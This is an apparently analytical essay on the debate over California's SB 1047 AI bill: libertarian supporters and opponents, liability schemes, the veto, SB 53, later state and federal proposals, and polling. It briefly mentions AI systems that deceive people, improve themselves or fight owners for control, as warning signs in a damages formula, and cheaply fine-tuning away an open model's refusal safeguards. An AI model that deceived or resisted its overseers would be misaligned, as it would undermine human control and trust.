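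Anthropic (2024) was less generous in its 21 August letter to Governor Newsom, placing the amended bill halfway between the original and its own version. It worried that having auditors judge whether a company had taken "reasonable care", under binding rules from a state agency, might bring back some of the pre-harm enforcement it had objected to. It also noted that the attorney general could still seek an injunction to enforce any part of the bill before any harm occurred.

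Anthropic concluded in its August letter that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain. Its co-founder Jack Clark posted the letter with the comment "This isn't an endorsement but rather a view of the costs and benefits". Mowshowitz thought the letter's details were favourable enough for a full endorsement, but Anthropic chose not to give one. A year later, when it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic criticized SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates". This was harsher than its August letter, in which it had praised SB 1047 for leaving the details of safety plans to the companies.

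Mowshowitz was also baffled that a company expecting extremely powerful AI soon would want to rely almost entirely on deterrence, no matter how irresponsibly a developer behaved. Shavell's work on companies that can't pay for the harm they cause supports him. Anthropic's proposal would work well for a $500 million accident at a rich company, but much less well for the worst disasters, which were the reason Anthropic wanted a law.

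### Should people who think AI is harmless mind?

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who had just finished two years at OpenAI, defended the bill in a blog post, *In Support of SB 1047*. He isn't one of the market-friendly supporters, and he ended the post with an appeal to Democrats, but an argument he made in the comments should interest libertarians. He argued that anyone who finds it ridiculous that current AI could cause serious harm should have no objection to a liability regime, because it "only starts to have non-negligible consequences" if such harm happens.

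His example was an accident caused by a bug in AI-written code. Companies already use AI to write code, and he expected some of that code to run dams and power stations soon. He would first blame whoever used the faulty code, but if the AI company had cut corners on its own safety plan, he didn't see why it shouldn't be liable too.

The argument works well for pure liability. Someone who thinks a model has a one-in-a-million chance of doing $500 million of damage should expect liability for that damage to cost $500 on average. They may still worry that a court will blame the wrong company, or that defending a lawsuit will be expensive, but neither can happen often if serious accidents almost never happen.

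But SB 1047 went beyond pure liability by imposing duties even on developers whose models never caused harm. If the yearly audit cost $100,000, that would be 200 times our sceptic's expected liability. Brookings wrote that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already happened, but that limit applied to the main fines, not to injunctions. Zac Henderson, a visiting law professor quoted in UC Law San Francisco's *Cal AI Safety Bill Expert Advisory* (2024), praised the bill's aims but feared that the paperwork would hurt small AI companies most and leave the market to the largest ones. The $100 million threshold would have spared most small companies, so his worry applies mainly to sizeable companies that are still much smaller than Google.

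A commenter named Neil replied to Aaronson that the planning rules might even make AI less safe. He argued that if something goes wrong, a company's best defence is that it did what everyone else was doing, so every company will file much the same plan. All the companies will then share any flaw in that plan, and they may all escape liability for it.

The bill did give companies a reason to copy each other's protocols, since courts would have compared a developer's protocol with those of its rivals. But a court could still have found the whole industry careless, as an American court did in a well-known 1932 case when it held the owners of two tugboats responsible for not having working radios, though few tugs carried them. A company with a better protocol than its rivals would also have had a stronger defence. Neil's objection is still a good one, because a cautious lawyer would probably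 tell a client to stay close to its rivals, which would be harder if companies didn't publish their plans.

### Answering for what other people do

Developers worried most that they would have to pay for other people's actions. Fortune (2024) reported that critics feared liability for the ways customers might use or modify their models. *Stop Losing on AI Liability* quotes Andrew Ng, who founded the research group Google Brain, comparing AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argued that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful, and we would lose blenders and dialysis machines as well as guided bombs.

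Ng's analogy exaggerates the bill's reach. A developer would have been liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care and its model had at least materially enabled the harm. Anthropic also said AI might differ from other tools because a developer can train a model to refuse to help with an attack. It agreed that courts shouldn't blame a laptop manufacturer when a terrorist uses its laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer can't realistically prevent it.

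This answer works much better for a model that stays on the developer's own computers than for an open one, whose safeguards anyone can train away. Nick Moran, another commenter on Aaronson's post, pointed out that the original developer would have had to guard against strangers spending up to $10 million to fine-tune its model, and against strangers combining the model with other software, with no limit on spending. He didn't see how anyone could test for all that. He thought the bill effectively outlawed publishing the weights of a covered model unless courts ignored the requirement.

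Aaronson replied with a deliberately extreme case. A company finds that its model can help almost anyone start a pandemic, trains it to refuse, and publishes the weights. A second person removes the safeguard with a day of computing, and a third uses the result to kill ten million people. Only the third person is a murderer, but Aaronson thought the other two were guilty of something like reckless endangerment. If fear of liability stopped the company from publishing the weights, the law would have the effect he wanted.

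Most libertarians could probably agree with him about that case, because the company knew what would happen. Moran worried about a company that can't know what strangers will do with its model. A court might well excuse such a company, since reasonable care doesn't require the impossible, but the company would have to spend the money and publish the model before learning how the court would rule.

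### Would more liability be better?

Weil makes the opposite criticism. He thinks negligence is too weak a standard because victims have to prove that the developer did something wrong, and with a technology that nobody fully understands, it may be impossible to say which precaution the developer should have taken. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* considers treating the training and release of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, with strict liability for the resulting harm. SB 1047 kept the negligence standard, so his criticism applies to it too.

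Strict liability still can't make a bankrupt company pay for a catastrophe. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil proposes punishing companies for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose an AI system does $10 million of damage, and one in a thousand such accidents would become a $1 trillion catastrophe. The average catastrophic harm per accident is then $1 billion. A court could add $1 billion in punitive damages to the $10 million, and a large company could pay it.

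Weil would allow punitive damages without any human malice or recklessness. SB 1047 let the attorney general seek them only under California's existing rule, which requires malice, oppression or fraud. His proposal would therefore be much tougher on an honest developer than the bill was. A court would also have to decide whether the chance of catastrophe was one in a thousand or one in a million, which would change the award from $1 billion to $1 million. People who object to officials guessing about hypothetical disasters may also object to juries doing so.

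Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed a formula for damages. He was less worried than many people about "foom", a sudden leap in which an AI improves itself until nobody can control it, but he thought that for every such disaster there would be many near misses. *Foom Liability* sets damages at D = (M + H) × F^N, where H is the harm, M is a fixed extra amount, F is a number greater than 1, and N is how many of eight warning signs helped to cause the harm. The signs include an AI that improves itself, deceives people on purpose or fights its owners for control. If H is $9 million, M is $1 million, F is 3 and four signs are present, the company owes $10 million × 81, or $810 million.

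The formula lets people who disagree about AI argue over fairly specific numbers, since a sceptic can ask for a small M and an F close to 1. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects uncontrolled AI to kill everyone, told Hanson that he could see the scheme helping if governments enforced it worldwide. Hanson's interest in liability isn't evidence that he backed SB 1047, which had no damages multiplier and relied much more on plans and audits.

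A reply on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Foom Liability*, proposes adding compulsory insurance, with the most ambitious AI companies covered for roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. It predicts that whoever had to pay for the damage would study the risks more carefully than politicians would. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends a milder mixture of strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses and larger punitive damages. It also recommends relaxing liability for technologies that prove safer than what they replace, as self-driving cars might, and free-market readers should like that proposal.

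The LessWrong author at first thought Hanson's scheme amounted to a near-total ban on building the most powerful AI. Under the scheme, a developer that couldn't find an insurer couldn't legally train its model, so insurers would decide who was allowed to build AI. A libertarian might still prefer this to SB 1047, since insurers compete with each other and lose their own money when they are wrong. But an insurer with $100 billion at stake would probably also demand a safety plan, test results and regular audits, and it could refuse to cover a company that SB 1047 would have allowed to go ahead.

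## Would a light law in 2024 have prevented heavier regulation later?

Some founders supported SB 1047 because they wanted AI to develop faster. Aidan McLau, of the startup Topology AI, announced in August 2024 that he backed the bill as an accelerationist, a libertarian and an AI founder. He compared the bill to seatbelts and driving licences, which he thought had kept governments from outlawing cars. "Light and early regulation is the path of optimal acceleration", he wrote. He thought a company with $100 million to spend on training could probably afford some auditing, but he promised to be the first to object if California began petty supervision.

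Justin Harvey, another founder, was more hesitant. He wrote that he hated regulation, wanted AI to go fast and didn't trust the government to be competent. But he thought the bill seemed "a reasonable first step" if AI was going to be the most powerful technology ever created. Harvey didn't call himself a libertarian, and a post of a few lines is weak evidence of his politics.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, warned opponents of SB 1047 that it was the regulation they wanted, "not crazy backlash laws if this one fails". Mowshowitz called that an excellent point.

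### How a light law might head off a heavy one

The most obvious way a light law could have prevented heavier regulation is by preventing the accident that would provoke it. Dan Hendrycks argued in Time that the AI industry needed to avoid catastrophes for its own sake, because a catastrophe could turn the public against it. The backlash would also hurt careful companies, which gives them a selfish reason to want rules that bind careless ones.

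A light law might also calm people down. The entrepreneur Mike Knoop dropped his opposition to SB 1047 after deciding that it would do practically nothing, but might reassure worried people and could head off something worse. He would still have opposed a bill that had a real effect. His version of the argument is weaker than Hendrycks's, because a law that does nothing won't prevent an accident, and voters are unlikely to stay reassured after one.

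Historical precedents support McLau's argument less than he suggested. Congress set up federal safety standards for cars in 1966, when Americans had been driving for more than sixty years and nobody was about to ban cars. Airport security is a worse precedent for him, because it shows how politicians may respond to a disaster under a light law by concluding that the law was too light. Before September 2001, American airlines screened their own passengers under fairly light federal rules, but after the attacks Congress created the Transportation Security Administration.

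Still, the light law could be worth accepting even if it weren't certain to prevent heavy regulation. Suppose heavy regulation would cost the industry twenty times as much as the light law. Someone who sees no other benefit in the light law should still accept it if it lowers the chance of heavy regulation by more than 5 percentage points. That person should reject it if it raises the chance, as Dean Ball thought it would.

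### Ball's bored regulators

Tyler Cowen had warned that new regulators would look for things to regulate. In June 2024, Ball explained how this might happen in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*. He assumed that within ten or twenty years AI would threaten the incomes of well-connected groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that those groups would be able to pressure regulators.

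He then asked readers to imagine working at the Frontier Model Division, the state office that the bill still proposed at the time. If terrorists were using AI to attack water plants, the FBI would take over. Otherwise, the division's staff would have little to do except file safety certificates, and they would want to show that they were useful.

In one scenario, parents start teaching their children at home with AI, and public schools begin to close. The teachers' unions complain to legislators, who turn to the one office that understands these models. The office has no authority over education, but it can re-examine the developer's certificate and ask whether the company really gave "reasonable assurance" that its model was safe. It sends the company a stern letter, then perhaps sues. The next year, the grateful legislators give the office more staff and power.

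Ball also found a clause that would have made this easier. A new model had to cost at least $100 million before the division could regulate it, but fine-tuned versions of such models only had to meet a computing threshold, which the division could lower at any time. He saw no reason it couldn't set that threshold low enough to cover nearly every model used in schools or law firms.

The August amendments closed that gap with a cost floor and abolished the division. This answered much of Ball's worry, but a state agency and its new board could still have updated the bill's scope, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) later noted. Ball had also said his worry applied however well legislators wrote the law, so no redrafting could fully satisfy him. Redrafting could not settle Alexander's worry about courts either.

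A reader pointed out a weakness in his story in the comments under the essay. Teachers' unions don't need a Frontier Model Division to lobby against AI. If a scandal breaks and no agency exists, the reader argued, politicians will write a new law during a moral panic, and it will probably be worse and broader than the one they could have passed calmly. Another reader compared SB 1047 to California's environmental review law, which people have used to sue over noisy college students as a form of pollution. That is a good example of a law being applied more broadly over time, but California's legislators later passed a bill to stop that particular use, so a law's reach can also be narrowed.

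### Should the bill's supporters join the left?

After the veto, some of the bill's supporters warned that the technology industry had rejected the best deal it would ever get. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked whether people worried about AI catastrophe should join a broad coalition for one huge bill that would combine SB 1047's provisions with the concerns of unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation.

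Critch had predicted that angry people would write a harsher law, and now some of the disappointed supporters were wondering whether to help them. This made the tactical argument less persuasive, because the people warning of a harsher law might help write it.

Ball replied the day after the veto in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He thought an "unholy alliance" of the AI safety movement with unions and "misinformation crusaders" could well succeed, and he pointed out that it had already begun. One of the bill's sponsors had recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union, some of whom dismissed the idea of catastrophic risk but liked anything that might hurt AI. He asked the safety movement not to join such an alliance, because he considered its members pro-science, friendly to technology and sceptical of big government. At the same time, he proposed splitting SB 1047 into smaller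 bills.

He was more afraid of rules on how people use AI. Such rules often apply only to "high-stakes" uses, but he complained that American law tends to define that category to include practically everything valuable. The official definition of critical infrastructure, for instance, includes casinos and ballparks. California already made prospective state contractors document all their uses of generative AI, and Newsom said he had signed 17 other AI bills that session.

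Alexander answered on Astral Codex Ten that a year earlier he would have told Ball not to worry, because the left would never have accepted an alliance with people like him. But two socialist magazines, Jacobin and Current Affairs, had treated the bill surprisingly fairly, and he thought the fight had shown the left that people who fear AI were willing to oppose big technology companies. He pointed out that America and its European allies had worked with some unsavoury socialists to beat the Nazis and remained capitalist democracies. He proposed comparing what Ball and the socialists could each offer and taking the better deal.

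He doubted that Ball had much to offer. The bill's authors had already watered it down a lot, and in his view the big companies had ignored the concessions and lied about the bill's contents. He thought Ball had to show that some hidden group of opponents would support a slightly weaker version. Scott Wiener later gave this view some support in an interview on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener 2025). Wiener recalled that he had sent drafts of SB 1047 to various people before introducing it, and that some who called it reasonable ended up opposing it.

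Public opinion also supported Alexander's argument. Supporters and opponents had agreed on neutral wording for a poll, and Californians favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25. Kevin Frazier, one of the podcast's hosts, doubted the value of such polls and compared them to asking people whether quasars will cause the end of the world. He may be right that few people had studied the bill, but a politician who wants to regulate AI needs voters who are uneasy about it, whether or not they are well informed.

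### The law California passed instead

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). After the veto, he asked a group of experts for a report. Wiener says two of the group's leaders had opposed SB 1047. He started the new bill with the least controversial parts of the old one, a public computing cluster and protection for whistleblowers, and then added recommendations from the report.

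SB 53 makes the biggest developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They also have to publish a report on each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The differences from SB 1047 are large:

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million |
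| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest fine | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million |
| Who can change the operations threshold | A state agency | Only the legislature |

An early version of SB 53 required audits starting in 2030 and let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. The legislature removed both provisions. California's Department of Technology can now only recommend changes to the law's scope, which goes about as far as a legislature can to address Ball's concern about bored regulators.

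On the podcast, Wiener called SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law. He confirmed that a company with no safety policy may simply say so, and he relied on embarrassment to deter companies from doing that. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company can also drop a commitment whenever it likes by publishing a new policy. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) judged that the ban on dangerous releases disappeared for political rather than technical reasons.

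Ordinary negligence law still applies. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that courts could use the published plans as evidence, much as they could have used SB 1047's protocols. A libertarian might like this arrangement, in which companies disclose and courts judge afterwards.

### Who came round to the weaker bill?

SB 53 was a fair test of Alexander's question about the hidden opponents, and some of them did exist. Anthropic, which had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It preferred federal rules but thought AI would keep advancing while Washington tried to agree on them. After Wiener wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI asking for suggestions, most of the industry's executives stayed neutral, according to an October 2025 newsletter from Project Liberty.

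Ball also came to give SB 53 qualified approval. Within weeks of the veto of SB 1047, he had told Lawfare that openness about safety plans was "just a good idea in general for the industry". In September 2025 he told Transformer he was about 75 percent confident that SB 53 would become law by the end of the month, and it did on September 29. He doubted that mandatory disclosures about biological risks would make ordinary Americans trust AI companies, but said this didn't mean the bill wasn't worth doing.

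That autumn, in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, he went further and proposed a federal law with a disclosure duty that built on SB 53. He had objected in 2024 that the danger was unproven, but he now wrote that there was enough evidence of AI's usefulness for cyberattacks and synthetic biology to justify "modest policy action". In exchange, he wanted a three-year ban on new state laws targeting AI developers over algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health.

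The libertarian Reason Foundation was also fairly pleased with SB 53. Its *California's AI law works by staying narrow* called the law a better first step than the "heavy-handed" SB 1047, but warned that legislators might turn to heavier regulation if the reports became box-ticking. There is already some reason to worry about this, since Musk's xAI has complied with the law using a safety plan that Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, considers bare-bones. Ball had also feared that regulation would ratchet up, but because of an overambitious regulator rather than an ineffective law.

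Other opponents did not change their position. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, and three more business associations opposed it unless it was amended. The last amendments came so late that some of them may not have had time to reconsider. Transformer reports that the complaints had changed from liability and prison to paperwork, trade secrets and the burden of fifty different state laws. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on both bills, concluded that some of these people were "just never going to be happy".

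Alexander was partly wrong. Some opponents of SB 1047 would accept a much weaker bill, without the audits, the ban on dangerous releases or most of the fines. Ball had offered to discuss audits as well as transparency and whistleblowers, but the legislature dropped the audits. The popular front hadn't formed either. Labour groups did support SB 53, but it was a narrow bill about catastrophes, with nothing about actors or disinformation.

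### New York, Illinois and Congress

SB 53 was early evidence against the prediction that a harsher law would follow the veto. New York's RAISE Act at first seemed to support it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, a provision close to the core of SB 1047. But the final law was much more like California's, and The New Republic describes it as a replica of SB 53.

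According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois are substantially identical, but New York also gives its financial regulator some power to write further rules, and Illinois adds independent audits. Each later state therefore added to California's law, which Ball could fairly call a ratchet. But neither had yet gone further than SB 1047, which included both audits and an agency that could write rules.

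Most state AI bills had nothing to do with catastrophes. MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) counted 1,093 AI-related bills across the fifty states in the 2025 session. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* objected to the broad package of AI laws that California enacted that year, including SB 53, because it thought the reports SB 53 required might expose trade secrets. Vetoing SB 1047 didn't stop legislators from pursuing AI regulation, and signing it probably wouldn't have either, because a law about engineered pandemics does little for a legislator worried about chatbots and children.

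Many free-market opponents had hoped Congress would preempt state AI safety laws. In June, Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) argued in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* that only the federal government should regulate AI models themselves. Ball also helped draft a federal bill against laws like SB 1047, which his co-drafter announced in From the New World's *Making SB 1047 Illegal*. If Congress had agreed, the veto would have given the industry several years with very few rules.

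Congress came fairly close to overriding state AI laws in 2025. The House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and a Senate committee proposed conditions on federal funding instead, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025). The Senate then rejected the idea by 99 votes to 1. Republicans tried again with the annual defence bill, which LawAI expected to fail, and Wiener compared the campaign to a zombie film because it kept coming back. The state laws were still in place in July 2026.

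Supporters of SB 1047 can cite the 99 to 1 vote as evidence that American politicians would not leave AI alone for long. It is weaker evidence for passing a light law in 2024, because the senators may have been defending children's safety laws or the states' right to decide for themselves.

### Heavier proposals in 2026

The best evidence for Critch's warning came from Washington. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the White House ordered a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test advanced models before release. Bullock reports that senior officials even considered mandatory licensing, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of drugs before they can be sold. In June, an export-control order took Fable 5 off the market.

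Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime and objects that the company got no due process. This was much worse by the standards of libertarians who had opposed SB 1047 for imposing rules before any harm occurred, because the bill would at least have required the state to ask a judge before stopping a release.

But it doesn't fit the tactical argument perfectly. There had been a frightening demonstration but no disaster. A light law was also already in force, and it didn't keep the administration from acting. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). McLau could reply that SB 53 was too light to reassure anyone, and that SB 1047's audits would have given officials more information. That may be true, but no California law could have stopped the federal Department of Commerce from using its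 own powers.

The incident also made Congress consider a proper law more seriously. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, copies some of SB 53's transparency rules almost word for word. It would also give a federal centre $100 million a year, the power to write regulations and the job of licensing independent auditors. In return, it would override state laws on AI development for three years. This is a big change for Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 ban, which would have replaced state rules with almost no federal ones. The draft is not heavier than SB 1047 in every respect. Bullock can't find a clear penalty for a company whose safeguards an auditor considers inadequate.

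Amodei's position has changed even more. In 2024 his company asked California to remove from SB 1047 nearly all enforcement before harm occurs. By June 2026 he was comparing politicians' slowness to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello (Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*). His September call for a slowdown in frontier AI development drew mixed reactions from policymakers around the world (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*).

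Amodei's proposals in November were much stricter than anything in SB 1047. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators working inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. Anthropic voluntarily took some steps towards these principles, but the plan was received without enthusiasm elsewhere, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. It is one chief executive's proposal, and Congress may well ignore it.

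### Why the same events suit both sides

A supporter of SB 1047 can argue that refusing a light law leads to heavier ones. Newsom vetoed a moderate bill, the industry tried and failed to get Congress to ban state rules, and within two years the federal government was pulling a model off the market and discussing licences. An opponent can argue that passing a light law leads to heavier ones, because California passed a much lighter law after the veto, which some free-market critics welcomed. Other states copied that law and added to it, and the heavier federal proposals arrived after it had taken effect.

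Both leave out the most likely cause of the heavier proposals, which is that the models became more dangerous. Trahan has said that Mythos persuaded her to support the federal draft. Anthropic would presumably have built Mythos, and it would have frightened officials, whether or not Newsom had signed SB 1047.

It is also hard to say what else would have changed if Governor Newsom had signed SB 1047. Perhaps the companies would have complied at small cost and everyone would have lost interest. Or a stronger California law might have made Congress more willing to override the states in 2025, leading to less regulation, at least for a while. Comparing California with other states helps little, because they were all watching California.

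It is too early to fully test either forecast. Critch and Hendrycks were worried about the reaction to a catastrophe, and no AI system is known to have caused one on the scale the bill described. Ball's forecast allowed ten or twenty years for regulators to go wrong. Events so far count mainly against the stronger versions of each view. The veto did not make a harsher law inevitable in California, and regulation does not always get stricter. SB 53 lost its audit requirement before it reached the governor, and Colorado replaced its controversial law on algorithmic discrimination with a milder one.

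## How far did the supporters divide free-market opinion?

Very few market-friendly people supported SB 1047, and some of those usually counted among them don't belong there. Alexander and Mowshowitz wrote so much about the bill that these supporters could look like half of a divided movement.

Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, is one of these. When he introduced the show's debate on the bill in August 2024, he said, "If I were the governor, I would sign the bill." He had leaned towards the bill in May, then nearly withdrew his support because revisions seemed to give too much power to a state board. He thought the board could easily do more harm than good, a worry a libertarian would recognise. He decided to support the bill after all because he believed the August amendments had removed the board. The amendments had abolished the Frontier Model Division and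 moved some of its work to another state agency, but the bill still provided for a Board of Frontier Models.

Labenz's one remaining complaint was that the bill's $10 million threshold for fine-tuning was too lenient on application developers, especially those selling AI agents that act in the real world. He is enthusiastic about AI products, but he didn't describe himself as a libertarian or argue like one.

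Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is harder to classify. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists him with Musk among people who praised the bill, but his praise was fairly faint. According to Coinspeaker's *Elon Musk Backs Controversial California AI Safety Bill amid Tech Industry Debate*, he replied to Musk's endorsement by asking what evidence there was that the bill would restrict open models, and offered a "charitable read" of its purpose.

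The following January, Buterin (2025) disagreed in *d/acc* that the bill threatened open source, because its cost thresholds probably excluded even Meta's Llama 3. But he had come to think it was "overfitted" to the technology of 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained an excellent model for about $6 million, far below the bill's $100 million threshold, and the costs of other new models were shifting from training to use. He also thought that armies were the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI, and that governments exempt them from safety rules.

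Buterin places his philosophy in the classical liberal tradition, and he prefers liability because it doesn't require legislators to predict the technology. He would hold users liable first, because they decide what an AI does, and he suggested also making the owners of hacked equipment liable for what an AI does with it. If liability weren't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. One version would use chips that stop working unless international bodies approve them every week. People who thought SB 1047 was heavy-handed have more reason to object to these controls.

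The table gives the evidence for each person's politics separately from their position on the bill.

| Person | Evidence of market-friendly views | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Asked governors to lift laws protecting car dealers; opposes "over regulation" | Endorsed, with hesitation |
| Scott Alexander | Blames the FDA for blocking competition; not quite a libertarian | Endorsed |
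| Zvi Mowshowitz | Campaigns against the Jones Act; opposes price controls | Endorsed |
| Aidan McLau | Calls himself a libertarian | Endorsed |
| Justin Harvey | Says he hates regulation and distrusts government | Judged net positive |
| Mike Knoop | Opposes anything that slows AI progress; otherwise thin | Opposed, then thought harmless |
| Vitalik Buterin | Identifies with classical liberalism | Rejected one objection; no clear endorsement |
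| Nathan Labenz | None clear | Endorsed |
| Scott Aaronson | None clear; appealed to Democrats | Endorsed |
| Dean Ball | Criticises regulation of housing and nuclear power | Opposed |
| Tyler Cowen | Distrusts regulators | Critical; spread Ball's objections |
| Adam Thierer | Works for a limited-government think tank | Opposed |

Five people with market-friendly views backed the bill, and only McLau called himself a libertarian while doing so. Others probably backed it in posts that attracted less attention, but even several times as many supporters would be a small group.

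The well-known economics bloggers don't seem to have endorsed the bill, including Alex Tabarrok, who writes Marginal Revolution with Cowen, Robin Hanson, Bryan Caplan, Scott Sumner, Noah Smith, Samuel Hammond and Richard Hanania. Not all of them are libertarians, and their silence doesn't mean they opposed it. But they comment on so many issues that if SB 1047 had seriously split free-market economists, one of them would probably have said so.

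### Did any free-market institution break ranks?

No free-market institution is known to have endorsed SB 1047. Several jointly opposed it in a June 2024 letter to the legislature. The copy published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) lists signatories from that centre, the Abundance Institute, the American Consumer Institute and ALEC Action, along with Thierer. In a separate statement, ALEC Action asked California to follow its roadmap to "principled, free-market AI policy".

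The letter also appears as R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*. Its first objection was that the "limited duty exemption" would make developers guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. That was a poor reading of the bill, because the exemption was optional and a developer who couldn't rule out dangerous abilities could follow a safety protocol instead. The signatories were more justified in calling the approach precautionary.

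In August a different coalition asked Newsom for a veto. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* lists R Street, NetChoice and TechFreedom alongside business groups such as the Bay Area Council. In the copy from NetChoice (2024), the signatories say they come "from across the ideological spectrum" and object mainly that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. They also regret that the legislature had reduced CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, to a feasibility study. That is an odd complaint for a limited-government think tank to sign, since even Mowshowitz disliked the cluster.

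The remaining institutions are harder to classify because their scholars often speak only for themselves. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a list of opponents published by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, quotes the Foundation for American Innovation's objection to the bill's "chillingly vague enforcement regime". The foundation did call the measures themselves "ostensibly reasonable", which is about as favorable as any of these institutions got. The list also quotes Ball, then at Mercatus, and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought the bill was "probably illegal". People at the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the National Taxpayers Union Foundation signed *Open Letter*, a petition for a veto.

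| Institution | Evidence of market-friendly views | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | Favours limited government | Opposed |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Technology think tank with a market-oriented outlook | Opposed |
| ALEC Action | Promotes free-market AI policy | Opposed |
| Mercatus Center | Market-oriented research centre | No known institutional position; Ball opposed |
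| American Enterprise Institute | Pro-market think tank | No known institutional position; Rinehart opposed |
| Cato Institute | Libertarian | No known endorsement; a scholar later rejected fears of catastrophe |
| Reason Foundation | Libertarian | No known endorsement; later called the bill "heavy-handed" |

Only individuals departed from the usual free-market position, and none of the five spoke for an established free-market think tank. Mowshowitz runs a small policy organisation, but he argued for SB 1047 on his blog. The think tanks had reputations to protect and had published arguments against precautionary rules for years, so making an exception would have harmed them more than it harmed a blogger.

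The alliance also outlasted the bill. In January 2026 Americans for Prosperity (2026) organised a coalition letter about federal pre-emption of state AI laws. NetChoice signed it, as did Thierer and the economist Vance Ginn, who had both signed the June 2024 letter.

### What the polls measured

Most polls found that Californians supported the bill, but the result depended heavily on who wrote the question.

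The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll in which 46 percent opposed SB 1047 and 28 percent supported it. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt 2024) reports that Rosenblatt's firm, Bold Decision, interviewed 1,005 likely voters online between 9 and 12 August. The firm first told them that AI might bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. It then described the bill as creating a state agency to determine how companies could develop AI models. It said small startups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" and companies might leave the state, but gave no argument in favour of the bill.

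The part about an agency had some basis, because the Frontier Model Division was still in the bill that week. The part about startups was misleading. Fines that large were possible only for a developer whose model was expensive enough to be covered, and few small startups spend $100 million on training. Wiener told The American Prospect that the question was the most manipulative "push poll" question, one designed to change opinions rather than measure them, that he had ever seen. The Chamber replied that the wording came from the bill. Even with that wording, a majority of respondents did not oppose the bill.

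Ball then wrote a fairer set of questions with Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulating AI. They polled 1,018 likely California voters online on 13 and 14 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Their main question described the safety protocols, audits, state board and lawsuits, then gave opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power and harm open-source AI, and supporters' argument that future models might help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. Voters in this poll favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25.

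AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* also reports follow-up results that are less favorable to supporters. After hearing more arguments from both sides, voters agreed with the supporters by 54 percent to 28. When the pollsters named prominent people on each side, the figures were 48 to 33. The lead had shrunk from an initial 37 points to 15. Some of the fall may come from differences in the questions' wording, but support for the bill was evidently less firm than the headline suggested.

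AIPI's earlier polls had similar results. AIPI's *New Poll* reports 59 percent support and 20 percent opposition among 1,000 California voters on 9 July, and its *Poll* from early August reports 65 percent support and 25 percent opposition. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, found 77 percent support in May. A poll paid for by a sponsor deserves the same suspicion as one promoted by the Chamber of Commerce, though the joint poll suggests that AIPI's figures weren't far off.

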